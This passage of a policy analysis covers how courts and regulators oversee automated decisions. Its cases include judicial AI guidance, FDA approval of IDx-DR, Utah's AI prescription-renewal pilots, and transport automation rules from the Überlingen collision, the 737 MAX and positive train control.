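Courts that review automated decisions by public authorities have also had to make rules for their own use of AI. Most of the rules adopted in 2025 and 2026 leave the decision to a judge but differ on how much help the judge may take from AI.

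Australia has some of the strictest rules. In a March 2026 guide, the Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand told judges that they "must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making", though they may use it in a supporting role. Kyrou (2026), in *Australian perspective AI and judging*, quotes this guide and the code for non-judicial members of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which he heads. Under the code, members may not ask generative AI what the outcome should be, have it write any part of their reasons, or ask for its comments on reasons they have already written. They may use it for general research if they check the results and enter no tribunal information. In August, the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) issued a separate direction on generative AI in its proceedings, adapted from the Federal Court's.

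In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India adopted a policy that forbids judges and staff in the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. Other uses of AI require approved tools and human supervision. Brazil's National Council of Justice is more permissive. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 lets judges use generative AI to help draft decisions, but not to make them autonomously, and the judge must review the text and remains responsible for it.

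Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, permits uses such as summarising text and advises against relying on AI for legal research or analysis. In a published decision that year, a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, said he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute about disclosure, checked the summaries, and decided the case himself. Because he disclosed this, the parties could raise it on appeal.

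Under a plan in Nevada, AI would recommend the ruling in a contested benefits case and a human referee would review it. Australian Public Law's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the procedure: a referee who agrees signs the decision, while one who disagrees revises the document and the department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the software. But disagreeing takes more work than signing and draws attention to the referee, which is a poor way to encourage independent judgement. The department could balance this by also investigating a random sample of cases in which referees agreed.

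The reasons for a ban affect how long it should last. Kyrou's reasons include unreliable output, confidentiality, and the oath that requires judges to decide cases themselves. Better models may solve the reliability problem, and GPT-5 already followed the law more consistently than federal judges in Posner and Saran's experiment. Secure systems may solve the confidentiality problem. Only the objection about the oath would apply to a machine that made no mistakes. It is also hard to distinguish deciding from supporting, because a summary that omits a party's best point can settle a case. Kyrou acknowledges that the chief justices' guide does not define supportive use.

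### What one judgment can change

Courts are most effective when the same legal flaw affects every case. Once the government conceded that averages could not prove Amato's debt, the same argument applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts. Judges can also make an authority produce documents it has refused to give anyone else, and they are independent of the minister whose scheme they are examining.

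Courts are much worse at finding faults that show up only across many decisions. A judge who sees one refusal cannot tell whether the software wrongly refuses 1 claimant in 100 or 1 in 5. Quashing the refusal may only send the claimant back to the same software. An authority can also find it cheaper to lose appeals than to change its system. Suppose an agency sends 400,000 false demands for $4,000 each and 1% of the recipients appeal. If all 4,000 win, the agency gives up $16 million and can still pursue the other 396,000 people for almost $1.6 billion.

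Public pressure sometimes overturns automated decisions faster than courts do. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, describes the algorithm that produced A-level grades for British school leavers in 2020 from data that included their schools' past results. The government abandoned those grades within days of their release, before any court had ruled. Students received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas Robodebt recipients received their letters separately and many were ashamed of owing money.

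US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026). In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo proposes that courts examine how a system was tested instead of trying to judge its output. He argues that courts already check procedure because they cannot easily check technical substance. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would require a new process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, so one audit could serve many cases.

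The proposal would give courts information they now lack, but its value depends on what the auditor tests. Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by the number of fortnights every time, so it would have passed an audit that checked only whether it worked as designed. A useful audit would have compared the software's debt calculations with people's payslips, and its method with the statute.

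Legislatures can also make each successful challenge help more people. They can require tribunals to publish their decisions, allow organisations to sue, as the Dutch groups did over SyRI, and let people with the same complaint sue together. They could also require an agency that repeatedly loses on the same legal point to either appeal or stop the practice. This rule would have forced the Australian government to defend income averaging on appeal or stop using it in 2017, more than two years before it gave up the practice.

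## Approving a machine before it is used

By the time a court quashes an automated decision, somebody has already lost a benefit or a visa. A regulator can demand evidence before the machine handles its first case. The regulator defines the permitted use, decides what the machine should be compared with, sets a pass mark and requires a trial. If it approves the machine, it attaches conditions, monitors the machine in use, and then widens or withdraws its permission.

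### The first machine allowed to diagnose alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the eye-screening software from the 900-patient trial described earlier. It was the first diagnostic AI the agency allowed to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images.

Clinics were permitted to use IDx-DR only on adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy (the eye damage that diabetes causes), and only with one model of camera. The software checks only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the clinic repeats the test in 12 months. The instructions exclude people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need to see a specialist whatever the result.

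The researchers fixed the pass marks before the trial, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test catches, so a test with 85% sensitivity misses 15 of every 100 people who have it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. The trial checked the machine's results against grades from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used more detailed images of the same eyes. Those grades served as the correct answers, not as a measure of how well doctors usually perform. But older studies had found that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between about a third and three quarters of cases, so the pass mark for sensitivity was demanding by the standards of ordinary practice.

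The trial took place in ten primary-care clinics. Existing staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the pictures after four hours of training, so the trial tested the software with the kind of staff who would use it. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR detected it in 173 of them (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, include a statistical adjustment.

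IDx-DR passed, but its true sensitivity could be below the 85% pass mark, because the margin of error ran from about 82% to 91%. If the regulator had required the whole range to be above 85%, the trial would have needed about 730 patients with the disease, assuming the same performance. It would have taken much longer, and many people with diabetes would have gone unexamined in the meantime.

The FDA attached conditions that also bind later devices of the same type. For example, makers must train users and have a protocol identifying which software changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and the FDA can order a recall. But incident reports are a weak check on screening software, because a patient it wrongly cleared may not lose any vision for years.

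The company also accepted liability for the software's diagnostic errors and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, argued that a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image should not be held responsible for a machine's reading of one. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a similar position on autonomous AI. The FDA had not required the company to accept liability, and another maker could have left it with the clinic.

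### What the FDA regulates in 2026

Much clinical decision-support software never goes through FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, advises health professionals rather than patients, and lets those professionals independently review the basis for its advice. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the laboratory result and guideline behind the suggestion can therefore go on sale without FDA review. Software that flags bleeding on a brain scan needs review because it analyses an image.

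In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. Its earlier guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The exemption relies on doctors to check the software's advice, but a busy doctor may not do so even when able to.

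A maker normally needs a new review before updating its product in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the FDA has had statutory power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes its intended changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release those changes without another review. For example, it might plan to support a second camera once the software has detected at least 85% of cases in 500 new images from that camera. Because the changes must be described in advance, a plan is of little use to a company whose supplier replaces the entire language model underneath its product.

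The FDA has not formally decided whether it has authority over AI that prescribes. Doctronic, the company in the Utah pilot, says it is practising medicine, but Aguilar (2026) spoke to more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts for *When is an AI doctor a medical device?* and found the question much less clear. Federal law protects a practitioner's freedom to use lawfully marketed devices, but this does not mean that a device counts as a practitioner. The Associated Press reported in July that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene, but that is a decision about enforcement, which a later administration could reverse.

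A state cannot waive federal law, which generally requires a licensed practitioner's prescription before a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah addresses this by having every prescription renewal carry a licensed physician's name, even where that physician has approved only the protocol that the AI follows.

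### How Utah set up its prescription pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is labelled a draft, but Doctronic and two state bodies signed it in October 2025. The state announced the programme the following January. The AI office could not act alone, because the Division of Professional Licensing had to agree to stop enforcing its own rules. The division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice over renewals that stayed within the agreement.

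It made a similar promise to the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions. If they do not deal with the patient directly, the division will not discipline them for unprofessional conduct merely because they are the named prescriber. The office's FAQ nevertheless describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as unchanged. The signed text is more reliable, and under it the physician's name is a weaker safeguard than the FAQ implies.

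A patient has to prove their identity and photograph the old prescription label before the chatbot asks medical questions. The physician's role shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered in the signed agreement | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Reviews each renewal after the AI has sent it |
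| 3 | All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI therefore supports decisions in phase one and makes them automatically after that. The state later tightened the rules for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

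Press and law-firm accounts disagree about the physician's role, partly because they describe different phases. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes renewals without a clinician's real-time involvement, which the agreement allows only from phase two. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a figure of 250 renewals for each drug class, which resembles the revised terms but not the signed ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks of a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires a physician to review every renewal in that phase. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so a physician was approving every renewal.

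Phase three may check too few renewals of less common drugs. If patients renew a drug 5,000 times a month, a 5% sample contains 250 renewals, and a 4% error rate would produce about ten mistakes in the sample. If they renew it 100 times, the sample contains five renewals, and at the same error rate the reviewer has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any mistake that month. A regulator can fix this by sampling a larger share of renewals for rare or dangerous drugs.

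### Which drugs the AI may renew

The list began with about 190 medicines for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its May memorandum that the list excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The same memorandum casts doubt on the last exclusion. It proposed that patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic already on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed current laboratory results for people on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, screening questions about bleeding before each refill, and a physician visit at about day 90. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about some of these drugs. The office has since removed two other drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats,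 and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

Critics also wanted the AI to see patients' full medical records. The office decided against requiring this, reasoning that many doctors and pharmacists renew prescriptions without them and that a strict rule would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. The comparison with existing practice is fair but limited. The office conceded that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the purpose of the pilot.

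### What the first five months showed

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
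| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Press accounts of Utah's AI prescribing pilot give different rates of agreement between physicians and the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports 91%, the share of recommended renewals that the first physician accepted. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians agreed.

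According to Doctronic's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, the figure of more than 99% in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study, which Doctronic's founders co-wrote, was not part of the pilot and did not test prescription renewals.

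The best single figure for the pilot is 91%. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Rechecking the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted might have revealed more disagreements. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The published percentages cannot confirm this, again because the second physician did not review the accepted renewals.

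The 91% figure measures how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the recommended renewals, which does not show that the renewals were safe or that patients did well on them. The blog post *If it looks like a press release* also criticizes the state for not publishing the number of cases. If there were 250 recommended renewals, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

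The absence of serious incidents in the early months is even weaker evidence. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. After 250 patients without serious harm, a rate of 1.2% remains possible. If none of the 1,250 patients in phases one and two were seriously harmed, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, so some of the evidence can come only from monitoring after approval.

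### Objections, and the step to first prescriptions

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused, and also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The board did so on 21 May, when it ratified the letter unanimously and voted to meet the AI office about regulating the pilots, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board did not stop the pilot, but its complaint that it learned of the programme only after the launch changed how the state approves later pilots. A board working group now reviews proposals with the AI office.

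Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who had commented on liability for the chatbot, published a more detailed criticism in March. According to Stanford's summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she found little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation afterwards. She also pointed out that automatic renewal stops doctors from using an expiring prescription to bring patients in for other checks. She warned of "scope creep", where a vendor can make large changes to a system once customers have accepted it, with less scrutiny than the system faced at first.

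The state has acted on several of these points. It published the five-month results, started an independent review, and proposed deleting the clause that denied malpractice liability. Its memorandum would also exempt claims over the pilot's renewals from a damages cap of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state now lists Mello among its advisers. Other objections concern the pilot's design. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review becomes occasional as such pilots progress, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for continued physician oversight.

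In October Utah went further and let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to diagnose acne and write the first prescription. Bruce reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI may choose only low-risk treatments that patients put on the skin. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes a system in Utah that still involves physicians, although patients don't visit one. In the first stage, two Utah physicians must independently approve every prescription. Before the AI can move to the second stage, its decisions must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it must miss none of its mandatory exclusions across hundreds of cases. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. In the third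 stage, they check at least 10% of cases each month.

This is a clear improvement on the Doctronic agreement, which lists measures such as physician agreement but sets no pass mark for any of them. A regulator must also define the measure along with the pass mark, because Doctronic's results would fail a 95% test that counted only agreement with the first physician but pass one that counted agreement with either physician.

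### A product, a practitioner or an experiment

IDx-DR and Doctronic took different routes to permission, and some researchers favour another, which is to license AI much as states license doctors.

| | Approve the product | License it like a practitioner | Run a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission covers | One stated use | A range of tasks in one field | One company's limited trial |
| Evidence before use | A trial against a pass mark | Examinations, then supervised practice | A safety plan and whatever tests exist |
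| After a major update | New review, unless an approved plan covers it | Retest before the new version inherits the licence | Review and amend the agreement |
| Main sanction | Recall or withdrawal | Restriction or suspension | End the agreement |
| Best suited to | A narrow task with a clear answer | Software that does many related tasks | A use that is hard to test outside real practice |

Product approval provides the strongest evidence but works poorly for general-purpose AI. A chatbot that can discuss any illness has thousands of uses, too many to test each in a trial. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has therefore called for a licensing framework with common standards for when AI is ready to practise, as TechTarget reports. Utah's slides outline one version, in which the FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing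 division can discipline the AI afterwards.

Licensing AI differs from licensing doctors in at least three ways. An examination works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about the kidneys can usually be trusted with easy ones, but software that answers the hard questions may still fail the easy ones. A company can also replace its model overnight after the original has passed. And a faulty program can harm more people than a bad doctor, because every copy makes the same mistake at once. A licence for AI should therefore cover a named version and a defined range of tasks, and suspension should take effect everywhere on the same day.

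A sandbox can produce evidence that no laboratory test would. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, sees the lack of proof that health AI tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would allow federal waivers lasting up to ten years. A ten-year waiver is too long to be much of an experiment, whereas Utah limits the first period to 12 months and requires a new decision to extend it.

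If the evidence is good, the state should replace the exemption with a general rule. In November Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would do this for clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft separates systems that act only after a clinician decides, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that treat patients without meaningful review. The company would be liable as a healthcare provider and would have no immunity from malpractice claims.

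### Whether approval blocks later lawsuits

Approval can take away a patient's right to sue. The US medical device statute bars states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court counts a jury's verdict as a state requirement. The scope of this preemption depends on how closely the FDA examined the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker part. The FDA had cleared the part only as substantially equivalent to an older device, a review that took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the agency had never set specific safety requirements for the part. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, which took about 1,200 hours on average, and the Court blocked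 the claims. A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the federal rules.

Federal law has no equivalent clause for drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court ruled for her because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own.

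Most medical AI has gone through the kind of clearance at issue in *Lohr*, so its makers can still be sued. IDx-DR went through De Novo, a route for new devices of low or moderate risk, on which the Supreme Court has not ruled. De Novo sets conditions specific to the device, which give a maker a better argument for preemption than the pacemaker company had in *Lohr*. Preemption does not arise in Utah, because the agreement there suspends enforcement by the licensing division and expressly preserves other remedies.

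When a maker has passed a demanding review, there is some sense in protecting it from a jury that sees only the harmed patient. But as Shavell's model suggests, protection removes the incentive to do better than the minimum. This is a particular problem with software because the maker may discover a weakness a month after approval and could often fix it cheaply. A legislature that grants protection could limit it to risks the maker disclosed, and end it if the maker does nothing about a known fault.

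### How courts check the regulator

Companies and patients can also challenge the regulator in court. For 40 years, US federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive and must respect any discretion Congress has given it.

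If the FDA ordered Doctronic to seek approval, a court would therefore decide whether prescribing software is a "device" without deferring to the agency. The choice of an 85% pass mark, however, is a scientific judgement, and a court would normally ask only whether the FDA had explained it reasonably and had evidence for it. *Loper Bright* thus leaves the limits of the FDA's authority more open to challenge than its standards, and Congress could make such challenges less likely by specifying who regulates AI that prescribes.

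Courts are much less help to someone who wants the FDA to intervene when it has not. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners had asked the agency to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. A Utah doctor who wanted a federal court to make the FDA examine Doctronic would face the same presumption.

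### Signs that approval is failing

Applicants often write their own tests. Doctronic's proposal, which listed measures but set no pass marks, became part of its agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that applicants may propose benchmarks but that it and the licensing agency must approve them. In Britain's AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical devices, the regulator advised on methods but the companies did all the testing and analysis, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. A company can run a sound trial of its own product, as the maker of IDx-DR did, if the pass marks are fixed beforehand and outsiders supply the correct answers against which the product is scored. The warning signs are a pass mark set after the results are known, or a measure changed after the first one gives disappointing results.

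Regulators can also approve more than the evidence supports. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Good results with blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence that it can handle those injectables safely. Utah sensibly requires each group of medicines to qualify separately, although 250 prescriptions are too few to reveal rare harms. The state also had about 40 new proposals awaiting review when it produced its slides, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three approvals in October that could lead to care without human review. A regulator should be worried if a new application relies mainly on the success of an old one, or if the number of approvals grows faster than the number of staff who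 check the monthly reports.

Delay can also do harm by keeping a worse human practice in place. Suppose clinics handle 50,000 renewals a month and get 4% wrong. A regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI would get 2% wrong, preventing 1,000 errors a month, and a 30% chance that it would get 6% wrong, adding 1,000. A six-month trial would show which is true.

**Expected cost of waiting = 0.7 × 6 months × 1,000 = 4,200 errors**

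**Expected cost of approving now = 0.3 × months until withdrawal × 1,000**

Approving an AI at once and waiting for a trial would lead to the same expected number of errors if the regulator took 14 months to detect and withdraw a bad AI. If the regulator could do so sooner, immediate approval would cause fewer errors. If withdrawal took three years, immediate approval would cause an expected 10,800 errors, and the trial would be well worth the wait. The calculation treats all errors alike, so it does not justify skipping a trial when a single mistake could kill someone.

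The length of testing needed before approval therefore depends partly on how quickly the regulator can act afterwards. Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. In its newer pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and every case then returns to a physician. Those powers are useful only if enough physicians are still available to take the cases back, and the state should check that there are enough before it lets a pilot leave its first phase.

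## Giving machines priority over people in aircraft, trains and cars

Transport law often requires people to use a machine, rather than just allowing it. Under international procedures in place since 2003, airline pilots must follow a machine's instruction over a human controller's when the two conflict. Legislatures and regulators made most of these rules, often after a fatal accident.

| Step | Who took it | What prompted it |
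|---|---|---|
| Large airliners in US airspace must carry collision-avoidance equipment (from 1993) | Congress, then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, that killed 82 people |
| Pilots must follow that equipment over a controller (2003) | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency | A near-collision over Japan in 2001 and the Überlingen collision in 2002 |
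| Many US main lines must have automatic train braking (2008) | Congress | A 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, that killed 25 people |
| New US cars must brake automatically to a set standard (2024 rule, not yet in force) | Congress, then the road safety regulator | Studies of everyday crashes |
| British driverless cars must be as safe as careful human drivers (2024) | Parliament | A review by the official law reform bodies |

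Courts had little part in these choices. They mostly decided who should pay after a crash.

### The last minute over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace that Swiss controllers in Zurich managed. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

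One controller in Zurich was working two screens and two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a backup mode without the visual conflict alert and disconnected the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

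Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and recalculates every second when each will come closest. At that height, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew received the instruction to descend.

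| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | No instruction from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the crew starts down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot obeys within seconds |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Still descending |
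| 21:35:10 | Still descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Still descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Still descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. When the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a delayed Airbus on his other screen. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

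### Why mixed obedience is dangerous

A simulation for the investigation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both had ignored it. The distances in the last two rows below are rough estimates that assume the Boeing stayed level and the Tupolev either climbed at the rate TCAS required or descended as it actually did.

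| Who follows TCAS | Boeing | Tupolev | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews | Descends | Climbs | Safe separation |
| Only the Boeing's crew | Descends | Descends | Collision |
| Only the Tupolev's crew | Stays level | Climbs | About 750 feet apart |
| Neither crew | Stays level | Descends | About 1,100 feet apart |

A pilot cannot know which row applies, because neither crew sees the other's advisory or knows whether the other will obey it. With a common rule, the same row applies to both crews.

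There were good reasons for that rule to favour TCAS rather than the controller. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The controller could learn of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio. TCAS also issues an advisory only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart or is about to fail. The BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can give.

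Giving TCAS priority also makes its faults more dangerous. The software could reverse an advisory only if the aircraft that would then climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft that collided were descending at almost the same height, so the software did not reverse its advisories. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have triggered a reversal, and the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision by following it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air traffic organisation, lists flaws in the reversal logic among the reasons for a new version. Europe did not require existing airliners to have that version until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

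### How the rule became clear

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory rules. Training guidance from 1997, which ICAO (2002) quoted after the collision, already told pilots to follow a TCAS advisory over a conflicting instruction from a controller. But ICAO's main operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The Tupolev's own manual called obedience to controllers one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, while the Russian practical training took place in a parked aircraft.

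An earlier warning came in January 2001, when two large airliners narrowly missed each other over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with a collision avoidance advisory. People on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) dates the investigation report to 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. ICAO wrote to governments that August and amended its procedures the following year.

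ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. ICAO also kept a general clause preserving the pilot's "best judgement and full authority", although the BFU thought this freedom was incompatible with how TCAS works. The EU rule quoted in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* is stricter, allowing an exception only for the safety of the aeroplane.

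The rule is clear, but pilots do not always obey it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from the busiest European airspace and found that pilots often did not follow advisories correctly. Some aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without instructions.

### The 737 MAX and misplaced trust

When ICAO gave TCAS priority, the system had been in monitored service for years and had helped in many recorded cases. There were far weaker grounds for trusting MCAS, the software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

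False sensor readings triggered Boeing's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. No regulator had decided that the software should overrule pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counteract it within seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once.

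US law allowed the FAA to delegate much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing changed MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, so that it could move the tail surface 2.5 degrees in one activation instead of 0.6. Some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not learn of the change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

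The revised software compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event, and leaves pilots enough control to counteract it. In 2020 Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of the company employees who do certification work. Delegating this work can still make sense when a company's engineers know the design best, but the regulator has to see any change that makes a failure more dangerous.

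### Trains that brake for the driver

In September 2008 a commuter train driver at Chatsworth, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The next month Congress passed a law requiring *positive train control* on main lines that carry passengers or certain very dangerous chemicals. The system tracks the train's position and speed, calculates the stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

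The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, began recommending technology such as positive train control after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. It later counted 154 accidents since that collision that positive train control could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people. Railways could have installed the technology voluntarily, but few did on a large scale.

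Cost explains much of their reluctance. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that over 20 years the rule would cost up to $13.2 billion and produce safety benefits of up to $674 million, a ratio of about 20 to 1. A regulator considering only expected losses would probably not have imposed it. Congress could reasonably give extra weight to disasters that passengers cannot prevent, but the same money might have saved more lives at level crossings.

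Congress set a deadline of the end of 2015 for railroads to install positive train control, then postponed it to 2018, with extensions available to 2020. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people on a stretch where the system was not yet working. By the end of 2020 the system covered all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that needed it.

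Britain chose a cheaper system. Regulations made in August 1999 required equipment to stop trains that pass a red signal, although it cannot always stop the fastest ones in time. Two months later, before railways had widely installed the equipment, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and the resulting collision killed 31 people.

### Automatic emergency braking

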